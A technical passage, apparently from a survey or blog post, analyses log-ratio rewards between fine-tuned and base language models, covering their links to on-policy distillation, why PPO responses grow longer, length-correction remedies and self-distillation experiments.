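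*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika et al., 2026) measured the effect in a puzzle world, using small language models trained from scratch. When the right action was rare, each run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The best predictor was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action succeeded. With about 35 such groups, a run had even odds of learning the action. If that number held for D, training with eight attempts per group would need roughly 44,000 groups. The threshold varied with the learning rate and model size, so 44,000 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

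Training would start slowly even with an exact gradient. It in effect minimises the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$, and as Fang and colleagues note, the gradient of this divergence for a token vanishes as the policy's probability for the token goes to zero. For D at the start of training, with β = 0.5, the gradient is about 0.0009. With the divergence from $\pi^*$ to $\pi$, it would be 0.33. Fang and colleagues use the latter divergence to transfer rare tokens, which makes their limit on the target more important.

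Finally, the updates are small. Zhang and colleagues typically used a policy learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ in their PPO runs, 20 to 200 times lower than their SFT learning rates.

Stopping early limits extrapolation in much the same way as a larger β. If each round multiplies the probability of every response by $e^{\eta r}$, for a small step size $\eta$, and then renormalises, a policy that starts from $q$ and has no KL penalty is proportional to $q\,(q/p)^{k\eta}$ after $k$ rounds. This is the optimal policy for anchor $q$ and β = $1/(k\eta)$. PPO follows this path only roughly.

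Zhang and colleagues used KL coefficients of 0.2 and 0.5 but did not name the anchor. If it was $q$, the usual choice, the optimum would be three to six times as far from $p$ as $q$ is, on the log scale. If it was $p$, the factor would be two to five. In experiments with other models, described below, a factor of 1.5 was already unstable in some cases. Zhang and colleagues' runs probably worked because they stopped long before the optimum. The distance the policy actually moved from $q$ would therefore describe such a run better than its β.

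None of this prevents the policy from learning features that are common across prompts. D may be too rare on any single prompt for the policy to learn, but a stock opening or an extra paragraph can appear on thousands of prompts. The policy then samples that feature often enough to learn it quickly.

### On-policy distillation as the case with equal weights

*On-policy distillation* trains a student model on its own responses to match a teacher's token probabilities. The usual objective is to minimise the KL divergence from the student $\pi$ to the teacher. With $q$ as the teacher, adding and subtracting $\log p$ gives

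$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the right-hand side is KL-regularised reinforcement learning with the log-ratio as the reward, $p$ as the anchor and β = 1. Since $p$ cancels, any other model that gives every response a positive probability could replace it. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) derives the same identity for a single token.

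So training on the coherent reward with these settings is on-policy distillation towards the SFT model. The reward minus the KL penalty is $\log q - \log \pi$. If $\pi$ starts as a copy of $q$, this is zero for every sampled response, so even the noisy estimates of the gradient are zero and training changes nothing. If $\pi$ starts as a copy of $p$, training moves it towards $q$, a model the developer already has.

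The equivalence breaks when β is not 1. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor, $1/\beta$ in the present notation, and show that this amounts to distillation towards $q$ plus an extra reward of $(1/\beta - 1)\log(q/p)$. A factor above 1 makes the student extrapolate beyond $q$.

In theory, a token's credit includes the rewards of later tokens, but Yang and colleagues, like other implementers, score each token only by its own log-ratio. At β = 1 the optimum is still $q$. At other values of β it shifts, because tokens get no credit for the later rewards they lead to. In the three-response example, A starts with "No" and the other two start with "Yes". With anchor $q$ and β = 0.5, this shortcut gives the responses probabilities of 7%, 15% and 78% instead of 5%, 15% and 80%. The difference is small here but could build up over hundreds of tokens.

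The experiments agree with the algebra at β = 1. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning on mathematics and then distilled the result back into the original model. The student averaged 46.5% on four mathematics benchmarks and the teacher 46.0%. With programming instead of mathematics, the scores were 60.8% and 61.2%. (They also found that mild extrapolation helped and that stronger extrapolation could be unstable, probably because the student fitted the peaks of the log-ratio.)

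Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, tested whether such a student learns to solve new problems. One of their teachers was a model trained with reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint as the student. Distillation raised the student's accuracy on three years of AIME competition problems from 20.9% to 37.1%. But the trained student's advantage over the initial one shrank as both got more attempts per problem. After extra sampling and manual checks, Cui and colleagues found no problem that only the trained student could solve. The initial student solved 73 problems at least once, and the trained one solved 65. This comparison somewhat favours the initial student, which got up to 1,024 attempts at the disputed problems while the trained one got 256. Still, distillation seems mainly to have made the student more likely to give correct answers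 it could already produce.

Raising the rate of correct answers from 21% to 37% helps a user who asks only once. But the teacher in this experiment had learned from a reward for correct answers, whereas an SFT model has learned only from pretraining and the demonstrations.

### The information argument

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why reinforcement learning should ever beat direct training on the same data. They start from the *data processing inequality*, a theorem in information theory stating that anything computed from a dataset contains no more information about the data's source than the dataset itself does.

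A reward model trained on preference labels is a function of those labels, so it can lose information about what people prefer but can't add any. Responses sampled from the policy don't add any either, because people don't judge them. The reward model scores them using what it learned from the labels.

The argument also applies directly to the coherent reward. The reward is a function of $p$ and $q$, and $q$ is a function of $p$, the demonstrations and some random numbers, so every score was already implicit in the base model and the demonstrations. New prompts add information about what users ask, but not about which answers are good.

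Swamy and colleagues also prove stronger results under idealised conditions. If the reward models and the policies can represent the same set of functions, and optimisation is exact, fitting a reward and then running reinforcement learning gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the preferences. For demonstrations, they prove without restricting the models that the average update of a version of SPIN with a linear loss is the same as SFT's, because the part that comes from the model's own responses averages to zero.

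However, the inequality concerns only information and doesn't account for the computation needed to use it. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but a program that starts with the rules can still improve enormously through practice. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out a gain from training on the log-ratio, but it implies that any gain must come from making better use of what the base model and the demonstrations already contain.

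### The gap between generating and verifying

In practice, reinforcement learning from preferences often beats direct training. Swamy and colleagues reproduced this result in a tightly controlled experiment, training Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. The offline version applied DPO to the human preference pairs. The online version first trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. The policy then generated 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and the worst. Both versions used the same optimiser and settings.

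The online version won more often, with GPT-4o as the judge. Even a policy that had already gone through offline DPO improved with a further online round, without any new human labels. Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations:

- The model's own samples might be intrinsically more useful. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on these samples come from a reward model trained on the old data, so it is unclear what the samples would contribute. They have no experiment that rules this out.
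- Offline methods might fail to keep the policy close to the anchor. But both versions used the same regulariser, and earlier work had found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not close the whole gap.
- Extra samples might make the optimisation easier even if they carry no information, just as extra filled-in cells make a Sudoku easier. To test this, they added prompts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the training set. The win rate barely changed.
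- Reward models might make better use of varied data. However, the online round still helped when all the preference pairs came from the SFT model alone.
- Reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar responses. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, so this only raises the question of why.

They prefer a sixth explanation, that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, a reward model only has to recognise paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to pick the right turn in every cell. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the data may be enough to train an accurate reward model but not an accurate policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, which is a much smaller set than the set of all policies.

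This explanation predicts that the advantage disappears when checking is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by limiting summaries to two words, which makes generation almost as simple as evaluation. The online round then improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. They also replaced the preference judgements with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human reference summary. Scoring by this measure requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it out. The online round then brought no improvement. The policy had not reached a ceiling, because a further pass of offline DPO improved it slightly.

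A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

This is good but not conclusive evidence for the explanation on one task. Two-word summaries also leave less room for any kind of improvement, and a reward model that predicts ROUGE-L badly would be useless for reinforcement learning regardless of why it predicts badly.

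### A reward as complex as the policy

The explanation requires a reward that is simpler than the policy, but the log-ratio between $q$ and $p$ is not obviously simpler than $q$. It is computed from the probabilities of two complete language models, not by a compact reward model trained separately.

Swamy and colleagues argue that a reward built from a policy's log-probabilities, such as the implicit reward of DPO, is better understood as a $Q$-function, which already accounts for everything that may follow a token. Getting the policy from a $Q$-function only requires taking exponentials and normalising, whereas getting a good policy from an ordinary reward requires reinforcement learning. Learning the $Q$-function is therefore as hard as learning the policy.

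Their measurements fit this view. A separate reward model was the most accurate on held-out preference pairs, followed by a reward made of a policy's summed log-probabilities, and then the DPO log-ratio. All three started from the same checkpoint and used the same data.

The *difference* between two complex models can plausibly be simple, especially after a short SFT run. Both $q$ and $p$ encode English grammar, and most of that cancels in the ratio, so what remains could be as simple as "answer the question politely". But $q$ already has any benefit of this simplicity, because it is the base model plus that simple change. Reinforcement learning with anchor $p$ and β = 1 would just recover $q$. In the setup of Swamy and colleagues, by contrast, the reward model is fit separately, and that fit can succeed where fitting the policy directly fails.

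SFT also doesn't automatically exploit a simple underlying reward. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives an example with two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate rewards. Under one reward only 0 is correct, and under the other both answers are. The demonstrator always answers 0. A learner that used both candidate rewards would answer 0 everywhere, which is correct in either case. But a policy that answers 0 on the demonstrated prompts and 1 on all the others also has the highest possible likelihood. If only 0 is correct, this policy is wrong on every unseen prompt, which can be almost all of them, and a log-ratio computed from it would reward those wrong answers. Real networks usually generalise more sensibly, but maximising the likelihood doesn't guarantee it.

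*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a more direct test of a judge that is no stronger than the model it judges. The experimenters trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to evaluate its own responses and used it as a reward model. The policy improved no more than when the same model was only prompted to act as a judge. They conclude that the judge needs to be more capable than the policy. This seems to conflict with the finding that small reward models suffice for summaries, although mathematical answers may be harder to check.

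In one contrary result, Swamy and colleagues improved a DPO policy's summaries using its own implicit reward. They sampled several summaries from the policy and kept the one with the highest DPO log-ratio, and the selected summaries won more often than the policy's ordinary output. This doesn't require the reward to be simpler than the policy. Selecting by log-ratio favours the responses whose probability training raised most, so it extrapolates the change made by training, much like the optimum with the trained policy as the anchor. A separate reward model still ranked the samples much better. The log-ratio also came from preference labels, so the result doesn't show that a log-ratio from demonstrations would work as well.

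The gap between generating and verifying therefore gives little reason to expect a gain from the coherent reward.

### What could still produce a gain

The most obvious candidate is extrapolation, which helps if SFT moved the model in the right direction but not far enough. Suppose that in the three-response example the demonstrators choose A, B and C with probabilities of 14%, 23% and 63%. An SFT run that stopped halfway to these probabilities on the log scale would give $q$ (30%, 30% and 40%). Training with anchor $q$ and β = 1 would then recover the demonstrators' behaviour exactly. The model could even surpass the demonstrators if they usually, but not always, chose the better response. If SFT has already gone far enough, or has learned the wrong features, extrapolation makes the model worse.

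SFT changes the model's behaviour unevenly on prompts outside the demonstrations, and training on responses to new prompts may also make that change more consistent. The experiment that nearly tripled the number of prompts is evidence against a large effect. But the added prompts were requests to summarise posts, like the original ones, and a wider range might do more.

Training on the model's own text could also matter by itself, since the updates then affect the contexts the model reaches. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared the same training objective on fresh responses and on datasets replaced only after each full pass. Training on fresh responses made the model's reasoning much shorter while its accuracy held up, whereas training on the fixed datasets shortened the reasoning only a little and substantially reduced accuracy. This shows that fresh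 data can matter a lot, at least for shortening answers, but not that it can improve a model whose only guide is its own earlier probabilities.

A developer could tell these explanations apart with a few control runs, each compared with the SFT model:

| Run | Possible sources of a gain over $q$ |
|---|---|
| Generate text from the extrapolated token probabilities, with no further training | Extrapolation |
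| Train a copy of $p$ with anchor $p$ and β = 1, on the SFT prompts | The model's own text |
| The same, on new prompts | The model's own text, new prompts |
| Train $q$ with anchor $q$, on the SFT prompts | Extrapolation, the model's own text |
| Train $q$ with anchor $q$ on new prompts, but on a fixed set of responses | Extrapolation, new prompts |

In the runs with β = 1, the target is $q$ itself, so if the student still outperforms $q$, extrapolation cannot be the reason. If generating from the extrapolated probabilities gives the whole gain, the only benefit of reinforcement learning is that it avoids running two models for every response.

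Some existing experiments come close to these controls. Fang and colleagues distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 4-billion-parameter base model with and without extrapolation, keeping the prompts and the on-policy training the same. The average score on three mathematics benchmarks was 47.2 with extrapolation and 34.2 without it, but both students remained far below the teacher's 77.8. The result doesn't show that the policy beyond the teacher is better, because extrapolation may only have helped the student approach the teacher faster. Each score also comes from a single training run.

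The gains over SFT that Zhang and colleagues report for the coherent reward could come from extrapolation, new prompts, training on the model's own text, or some combination of these. They varied how much their SFT data overlapped with the PPO prompts, but every PPO run started from $q$ and used prompts from UltraFeedback. They did not report a run on the SFT prompts alone, or one with anchor $p$ and β = 1, so their results can't separate these explanations.

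## The training procedure and the problem of length

Self-Rewarding PPO, which Zhang and colleagues released in October 2025, trains a language model with ordinary PPO but uses an unusual reward, the log-ratio between the model's SFT version and its base. Its other distinguishing features are mostly its settings and where in the response it gives the reward. That placement determined whether training worked, because responses kept getting longer when every token received its own reward.

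### The algorithm

1. Fine-tune the base model $p$ on demonstrations to get $q$. Zhang and colleagues mainly used Tulu-v2-mix, a collection of 326,000 instruction examples, usually for two passes in batches of 128.
2. Freeze $p$ and $q$, and make two trainable copies of $q$. One copy is the policy $\pi$. The other becomes the critic, which outputs a single number instead of next-token probabilities.
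3. Train the critic alone on 35 batches of 1,024 responses.
4. Sample responses from $\pi$ to a batch of prompts, which need no answers.
5. Run each response through $q$ and $p$, add up the differences in log-probability over its tokens, and give the sum to the last token as its reward. Subtract the KL penalty.
6. Update the critic and the policy in batches of 128, with PPO's usual clipping at 0.2.
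7. Go back to step 4, and stop after two or three passes through the prompts.

The name is slightly misleading, because two frozen models supply the reward, not the policy being trained. Any flaw in $q$ therefore stays in the reward for the whole run.

### Memory and computing time

Four networks take part, assuming that the anchor is either $q$ or $p$. The two trained ones dominate the memory. A frozen model needs about 2 bytes per parameter in a 16-bit format. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser, needs about 16: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a 32-bit copy of the weight and two running averages. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this rule of thumb gives:

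| Network | Job | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi$ | Writes the responses and learns | 112 GB |
| Critic | Predicts the reward still to come, and learns | 112 GB |
| $q$ | Half of the reward, and probably the anchor | 14 GB |
| $p$ | The other half of the reward | 14 GB |

The total of 252 GB would fill more than three 80 GB GPUs, not counting intermediate results and any extra copy of the policy for fast text generation. Standard PPO also needs four networks, with a reward model in place of $p$, so the log-ratio removes the need for labels but does not reduce memory use. Dropping the critic would cut the total by 44%. Zhang and colleagues mention RLOO and GRPO as possible replacements for PPO, but use only PPO in their experiments.

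Scoring responses takes much less time than generating them. Zhang and colleagues built on OpenRLHF, an open-source training library. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports timings for each stage with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 16 GPUs. One round of 1,024 prompts took 471 seconds, including 263 for generation, 171 for training and 33 for scoring. At that speed, two or three passes over the 64,000 prompts in UltraFeedback would take roughly 16 to 25 hours.

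### The anchor and the small steps

Zhang and colleagues do not identify the anchor. They used the OpenRLHF library, and Hu and colleagues describe its penalty as a divergence from the SFT model, which suggests that the anchor was $q$. But the library lets users load a different model as the anchor, so this is not certain. The choice affects training from the first update. The penalty starts at zero if the anchor is $q$, because $\pi$ starts as a copy of $q$, but at β times the reward if the anchor is $p$. In the second case, it initially cancels 20% or 50% of the reward at the two coefficients Zhang and colleagues used.

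Those coefficients, 0.2 and 0.5, are much larger than the default of 0.01 in OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide*, but the comparison doesn't mean much because a trained reward model's scores have no natural unit. Here, the log-ratio and the KL penalty are both differences in log-probability, so a coefficient near 1 is sensible.

The learning rate is more unusual. Hu and colleagues trained their policy at $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and their critic at $9 \times 10^{-6}$. Zhang and colleagues kept the critic's rate but cut the policy's tenfold, to $5 \times 10^{-8}$. At each step, Adam changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. If the runs used all the UltraFeedback prompts, with one update per batch of 128, they had 1,000 to 1,500 steps, and no weight could have moved much more than 0.000075. The same calculation for supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B gives 0.05, almost 700 times as much.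 In the 16-bit format that OpenRLHF uses by default, neighbouring values near 0.01 are 0.00006 apart, so a weight of that size could shift by about one of these increments.

Billions of tiny changes in a consistent direction can alter what a model writes, but these runs test only a small departure from $q$. Zhang and colleagues tried three policy learning rates and reported results for the highest in every setup. An even higher rate might have worked better, or they may have already known it was unstable.

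### A reward for every token or one at the end

The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, so there are two obvious ways to assign it as a reward. The token-level version gives each token its own $\log(q/p)$ as soon as it is generated. The end-of-response version gives the whole sum to the last token and zero to the others.

The token-level version looks better in theory. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that a single reward at the end sends much the same signal to every token, including those that didn't help. A separate reward model usually provides only that single reward, but the log-ratio gives a score for each token without extra work.

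When Zhang and colleagues rewarded each token, the model wrote longer and longer responses, and their quality fell. They explain that almost every token had a non-negative reward, whether or not it improved the response, and that the token ending the response received no distinct reward. The policy could therefore collect more reward by continuing to write. The runaway growth stopped when they moved the whole reward to the end of the response, and they conclude that this removed the policy's incentive to write excessively long responses.

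Watson and colleagues' robots had the same problem and put off finishing their tasks. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) had described it earlier, and *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls it *survival bias*. Rewards that are always negative cause the opposite, *termination bias*, where the agent ends the episode as soon as it can. Both biases arise because the reward after an episode ends is implicitly zero.

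### Does the explanation hold?

The claim that rewards are non-negative is right on average. At the start of training, the policy is $q$, and the average log-ratio under $q$ is a KL divergence for each next token, as it is for whole responses. A KL divergence is never negative, but individual tokens can still score below zero, as the second token of response B did in the three-response example. After the policy $\pi$ moves away from $q$, the expected reward is the divergence from $\pi$ to $p$ minus the divergence from $\pi$ to $q$. It stays positive as long as $\pi$ is closer to $q$ than to $p$, which is very likely after such small steps.

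The claim about the end token is less convincing, since that token gets a log-ratio like any other. Suppose that at the natural end of an answer $q$ stops with probability 0.8 and $p$ with probability 0.3. Stopping then earns a reward of 0.98, while continuing earns about −1.25, the log of 0.2/0.7. But a policy that continues can collect a similar reward for stopping later, so it loses only 1.25 points by delaying. If the extra tokens earn 0.05 each, 25 of them make up the loss.

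Even a very large reward for the end token wouldn't change this. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, found that a Qwen3 base model gives a probability of about $10^{-11}$ to the token that the chat version normally uses to end its replies. If $q$ had learned to use that token, the log-ratio would add about 25 points to the response's reward. But a response would get those points whether it ended now or 500 tokens later, and would miss them only if it never ended.

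Without discounting, moving the reward to the end of the response doesn't remove the incentive to write more, because the token rewards add up to the end-of-response reward by definition. Every response earns the same total in both versions, so the same policy is optimal for both. A superfluous paragraph with a positive log-ratio raises that total by the same amount in either version. The difference in behaviour has to come from how PPO estimates advantages, or from some other step between the reward and the update.

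### The same objective with different updates

PPO usually computes advantages by *generalised advantage estimation*. With no discounting, the formula is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \geq 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

where $\hat{V}$ is the critic's prediction and $\hat{V} = 0$ after the end. Each $\delta_t$ measures how much better things went at one token than the critic expected. The parameter λ, here between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of surprises that come later. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.95. As Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, point out, a reward at the end of a response of length $T$ then reaches token $t$ scaled by $\lambda^{T-t}$. At λ = 0.95, half of it is gone after 14 tokens and 99.4% after 100. Earlier tokens can learn about the reward only through the critic.

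Suppose a policy has just written a 200-token answer with a log-ratio of 0.05 per token. It can stop, for a total reward of 10, or write another 100 tokens at 0.05 each and then stop, for a total of 15. It currently chooses each option half the time. The end token adds no reward and the KL penalty is zero, so the objective is 5 points higher for the longer response. The table shows how much the estimated advantage of continuing exceeds that of stopping.

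| λ | Critic | Reward on every token | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | +5 | +5 |
| 0.95 | Exact | +5 | +5 |
| 0.95 | Right at this point, but predicts the same value everywhere | +3.5 | +2.5 |
| 0.95 | Predicts 0 everywhere | +1.0 | −9.9 |

In the last row, the two versions favor opposite choices. With rewards on every token, the rewards for the next few dozen tokens make continuing the better choice for the policy. With the reward at the end, stopping gives the full 10 points immediately, while the 15 points for continuing are worth only 0.09 after discounting over 100 tokens.

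If the critic is exact, the two versions are identical at every token, for any λ. In the end-of-response version, the correct prediction is the log-ratio accumulated so far plus the log-ratio expected from the remaining tokens. When the policy writes a token with a log-ratio of 0.05, the accumulated part rises by 0.05, which is the reward the token-level version would give for that token, so every $\delta_t$ is the same in both versions. With λ = 1, the critic's errors don't matter on average either, because they only shift the baseline. For this estimator, the two versions differ systematically only if λ is below 1 *and* the critic is wrong.

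The critic is more likely to be wrong in the end-of-response version. It has to estimate how the text so far compares under $q$ and $p$, although it started as a copy of $q$ and is never given the output of $p$. In the token-level version, it only has to predict future rewards.

Critic errors alone can change the length of responses. Yuan and colleagues trained a model on competition mathematics with a rule-based checker that did not favour any length, and the responses still became much shorter. They had initialised the critic from a reward model, which gives low scores to unfinished text. The critic's predictions tended to rise as a response went on, so early tokens appeared better than expected, and the policy learned to favour them over later ones. They then trained the critic to convergence on responses from a fixed policy, and used λ = 1 for the critic's targets while keeping a lower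 value for the policy. The score on AIME problems was 49.0 with both changes and 5.6 without them. *VAPO* (2025) adopted both changes.

Zhang and colleagues' critic was probably not as bad as the one in the last row. It had been trained on about 36,000 responses before the policy started to learn, and in their formulas its target is the full reward, with no decay. The table therefore shows that the end-of-response version *can* hide the incentive to write more, but not that it did in their runs.

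Reward clipping is another possible cause. By default, OpenRLHF now limits raw rewards to between −10 and 10 before it computes advantages. A single token's log-ratio rarely gets near these limits, but the sum over a long response easily can. In the example, the answer has already earned 10 points before the extra paragraph, so the paragraph would add nothing to a clipped end-of-response reward but would still add 5 points in the token-level version. Clipping would therefore give the two versions different objectives, which would explain the result. But Zhang and colleagues used an earlier version of the library and don't say whether they clipped rewards.

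One extra run, using the end-of-response reward with λ = 1 and no clipping, would help to separate these accounts. If responses also grow without limit in that run, the objective causes the growth, and the published fix works by optimising that objective less faithfully. This outcome seems more likely, although λ = 1 also makes the updates noisier, and with tiny learning rates the growth might take a long time to appear.

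Responses appear to have gotten longer even with the reward at the end. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, the plain win rate of Mistral-7B rose from 4.6% to 13.2%, but the length-corrected rate rose only from 9.0% to 12.5%. Longer answers are the obvious explanation for the larger gain in the plain rate.

### Length growth in on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation also rewards each token with a log-ratio, but the ratio is between the teacher's probability for the token and the student's. In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained three pairs of models on mathematics and saw the same abrupt failure in each. Within about 30 training steps, almost all responses reached the length limit, many of them with repetitive text, and accuracy collapsed. Repetitive tokens had larger rewards than other tokens from the beginning, but they were too rare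 to matter. After the collapse they made up about 30% of all tokens, and their average rewards were four to nine times those of other tokens. Adding a KL constraint towards a reference model and some training on complete worked solutions prevented the collapse.

Yang, Yu and colleagues trace some of these failures to mismatched end tokens. Their students were base models and their teachers were chat models, which often end a response with a different special token. A student that ended a response with its own token got a negative reward, and its probability of stopping fell from about 0.8 to almost zero. Allowing either token to end the response made no difference, because the student practically never produced the teacher's token. Treating all end tokens as a single action largely solved the problem in Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Self-Rewarding PPO avoids the problem by starting from $q$,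 but anyone who trains a copy of $p$ towards $q$ should check for it. In K2-Horizon, responses started to grow again late in training despite the correction, so mismatched tokens are not the only cause.

They also prove that scoring each token only by its own log-ratio pushes the student less towards stopping than the full objective would. In distillation, each further token is expected to add to the penalty, because the student will differ from the teacher there too, and the token-level score ignores this. With the log-ratio between $q$ and $p$, the sign flips. Further tokens are expected to add reward, so an update that ignores later tokens underestimates the benefit of continuing, as in the last row of the table, where the token-level version counts 1 point out of 5. The objective itself therefore explains why the token-level version of Self-Rewarding PPO produced ever longer responses,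 since ignoring later tokens would have weakened that effect.

### Correcting for length

A more direct remedy is to change the objective. Dividing the log-ratio by the number of tokens gives the 200-token answer and its 300-token extension the same score of 0.05, so padding no longer pays. This *length normalisation* has side effects:

- It can reward brevity too much. A three-token reply with an average log-ratio of 0.5 beats both answers, and if the demonstrations share a distinctive opening, every ordinary token after it dilutes the score.
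- The KL coefficient needs a new scale. For 200-token responses the reward becomes 200 times smaller, so β = 0.5 acts like β = 100 and the policy would hardly leave the anchor.
- The optimal policy becomes proportional to $b\,(q/p)^{1/(\beta |y|)}$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Long responses then extrapolate less than short ones.

Alternatively, a developer can subtract a fixed penalty $c$ for each token, which makes the reward $\log(q/p) - c\,|y|$. This is still a sum over tokens, so the token-level and end-of-response versions still share an objective. A natural choice for $c$ is the average log-ratio per token in responses from $q$. With $c = 0.05$, the extra paragraph in the example would add nothing to the reward. Too large a penalty brings back termination bias, and a single penalty can't suit every prompt, because some questions need long answers.

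*A Long Way to Go* (2023) tested a penalty of this kind with ordinary reward models. It added $(1 - |y|/N)\,\sigma$ to the reward, where $N$ is a maximum length and $\sigma$ is a running estimate of how much rewards vary, which in effect deducts $\sigma/N$ per token. The resulting responses were often much shorter than those from standard PPO, but still longer than those from the SFT model. The reward model always scored them lower than responses from standard PPO, and in some runs the reward did not rise at all. *Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation* (2024) applies a length-weighted penalty of adjustable strength directly to the token rewards.

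Zhang and colleagues report no run with either correction. In their formula, a response that hits the length limit still gets its full log-ratio at the last token, as if it had finished properly. OpenRLHF now has options to penalise such responses, which would at least discourage the model from running to the limit.

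## Log-ratios from other pairs of models

The log-ratio formula works for any two models, and much of the research on it in 2026 uses pairs other than an SFT model and its base. Let $m^+$ be the model whose behaviour the developer wants more of, and $m^-$ the model to compare it with. They replace $q$ and $p$ respectively, so the reward is $\log(m^+/m^-)$ and the optimal policy for anchor $b$ is proportional to $b\,(m^+/m^-)^{1/\beta}$.

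| $m^+$ | $m^-$ | Anchor | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with a demonstration or feedback in its prompt | The same model without it | The same model | The extra text |
| A teacher | The student's initial checkpoint, or the teacher's | Same as $m^-$ | Mostly reinforcement learning |
| A small model after reinforcement learning | The small model before it | A stronger student | Reinforcement learning |

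### A model with and without a demonstration

Language models can often follow an example in their prompt without any training, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turn this ability into a reward. Their method gives one model two roles. The student gets only a question $x$. The teacher gets the same question, a demonstration $c$ and an instruction to write a response of its own, including its reasoning. The student writes a response, and each token earns

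$$\log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the model must pick a software tool for a request. The right tool has a probability of 0.2 without the demonstration and 0.9 with it, so picking it earns a reward of 1.50. Picking a wrong tool whose probability drops from 0.6 to 0.05 earns a reward of −2.48.

The current model without the demonstration is both $m^-$ and the anchor. With β = 1 the optimal policy is therefore the teacher, and the method is a form of on-policy distillation. The model learns to respond without the demonstration as it would with one. (In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results with the KL divergence from the teacher to the student, for which the reward interpretation no longer holds exactly.)

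The coherent reward trains $q$ on demonstrations with SFT, and $q$ can then score responses to any prompt. Self-distillation instead puts a demonstration in the prompt, so it can only train on questions that have their own demonstrations.

The method assumes that a model with a demonstration in its prompt (the teacher) behaves roughly like the best policy close to the current one. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ToolAlpaca, a benchmark for choosing the right call to a software tool. Accuracy was 42% without demonstrations and 100% with them. The perfect score isn't surprising, because the demonstration contains the correct call, but they also read 50 of the teacher's responses and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for an SFT model.

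Using a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher gave stable training but worse results, because the teacher didn't improve along with the student. Using the student's latest weights made training unstable, because small random changes in the student also changed its target. Using a running average of the student's weights avoided both problems.

### New skills and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues compared self-distillation with SFT on the same demonstrations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions. After each run, they also tested the model on six older benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. All numbers in the table are percentages.

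| | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task, original model | 32.1 | 42.9 | 30.1 |
| New task, SFT | 66.2 | 63.2 | 35.5 |
| New task, self-distillation | 70.2 | 70.6 | 40.2 |
| Older benchmarks, original model | 65.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| Older benchmarks, SFT | 53.4 | 56.0 | 60.2 |
| Older benchmarks, self-distillation | 64.5 | 65.4 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation scored four to seven points higher than SFT on the new tasks and lost at most one point on the older ones. SFT damaged instruction following the most. Training on chemistry lowered the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, from 74.3 to 35.3 with SFT and to 66.8 with self-distillation. When the researchers trained one model on the three tasks in sequence, self-distillation kept the earlier skills, while SFT lost much of each skill once training moved on to the next task.

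The comparison on forgetting is somewhat unfair to SFT, because Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by accuracy on the new task alone. A gentler SFT run might have forgotten less. To reverse the forgetting, they tried following SFT with on-policy distillation from the original model on general prompts. For chemistry, this brought the score on the older benchmarks back up to 60.2 and barely changed performance on the new task.

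SFT can also harm a model that already reasons at length, if the demonstrations contain only short answers. Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 31.2% on the medical questions before training, 23.5% after SFT and 43.7% after self-distillation. Its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 with SFT, but only to 4,180 with self-distillation. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with an example in its prompt, and it still reasons in its usual way.

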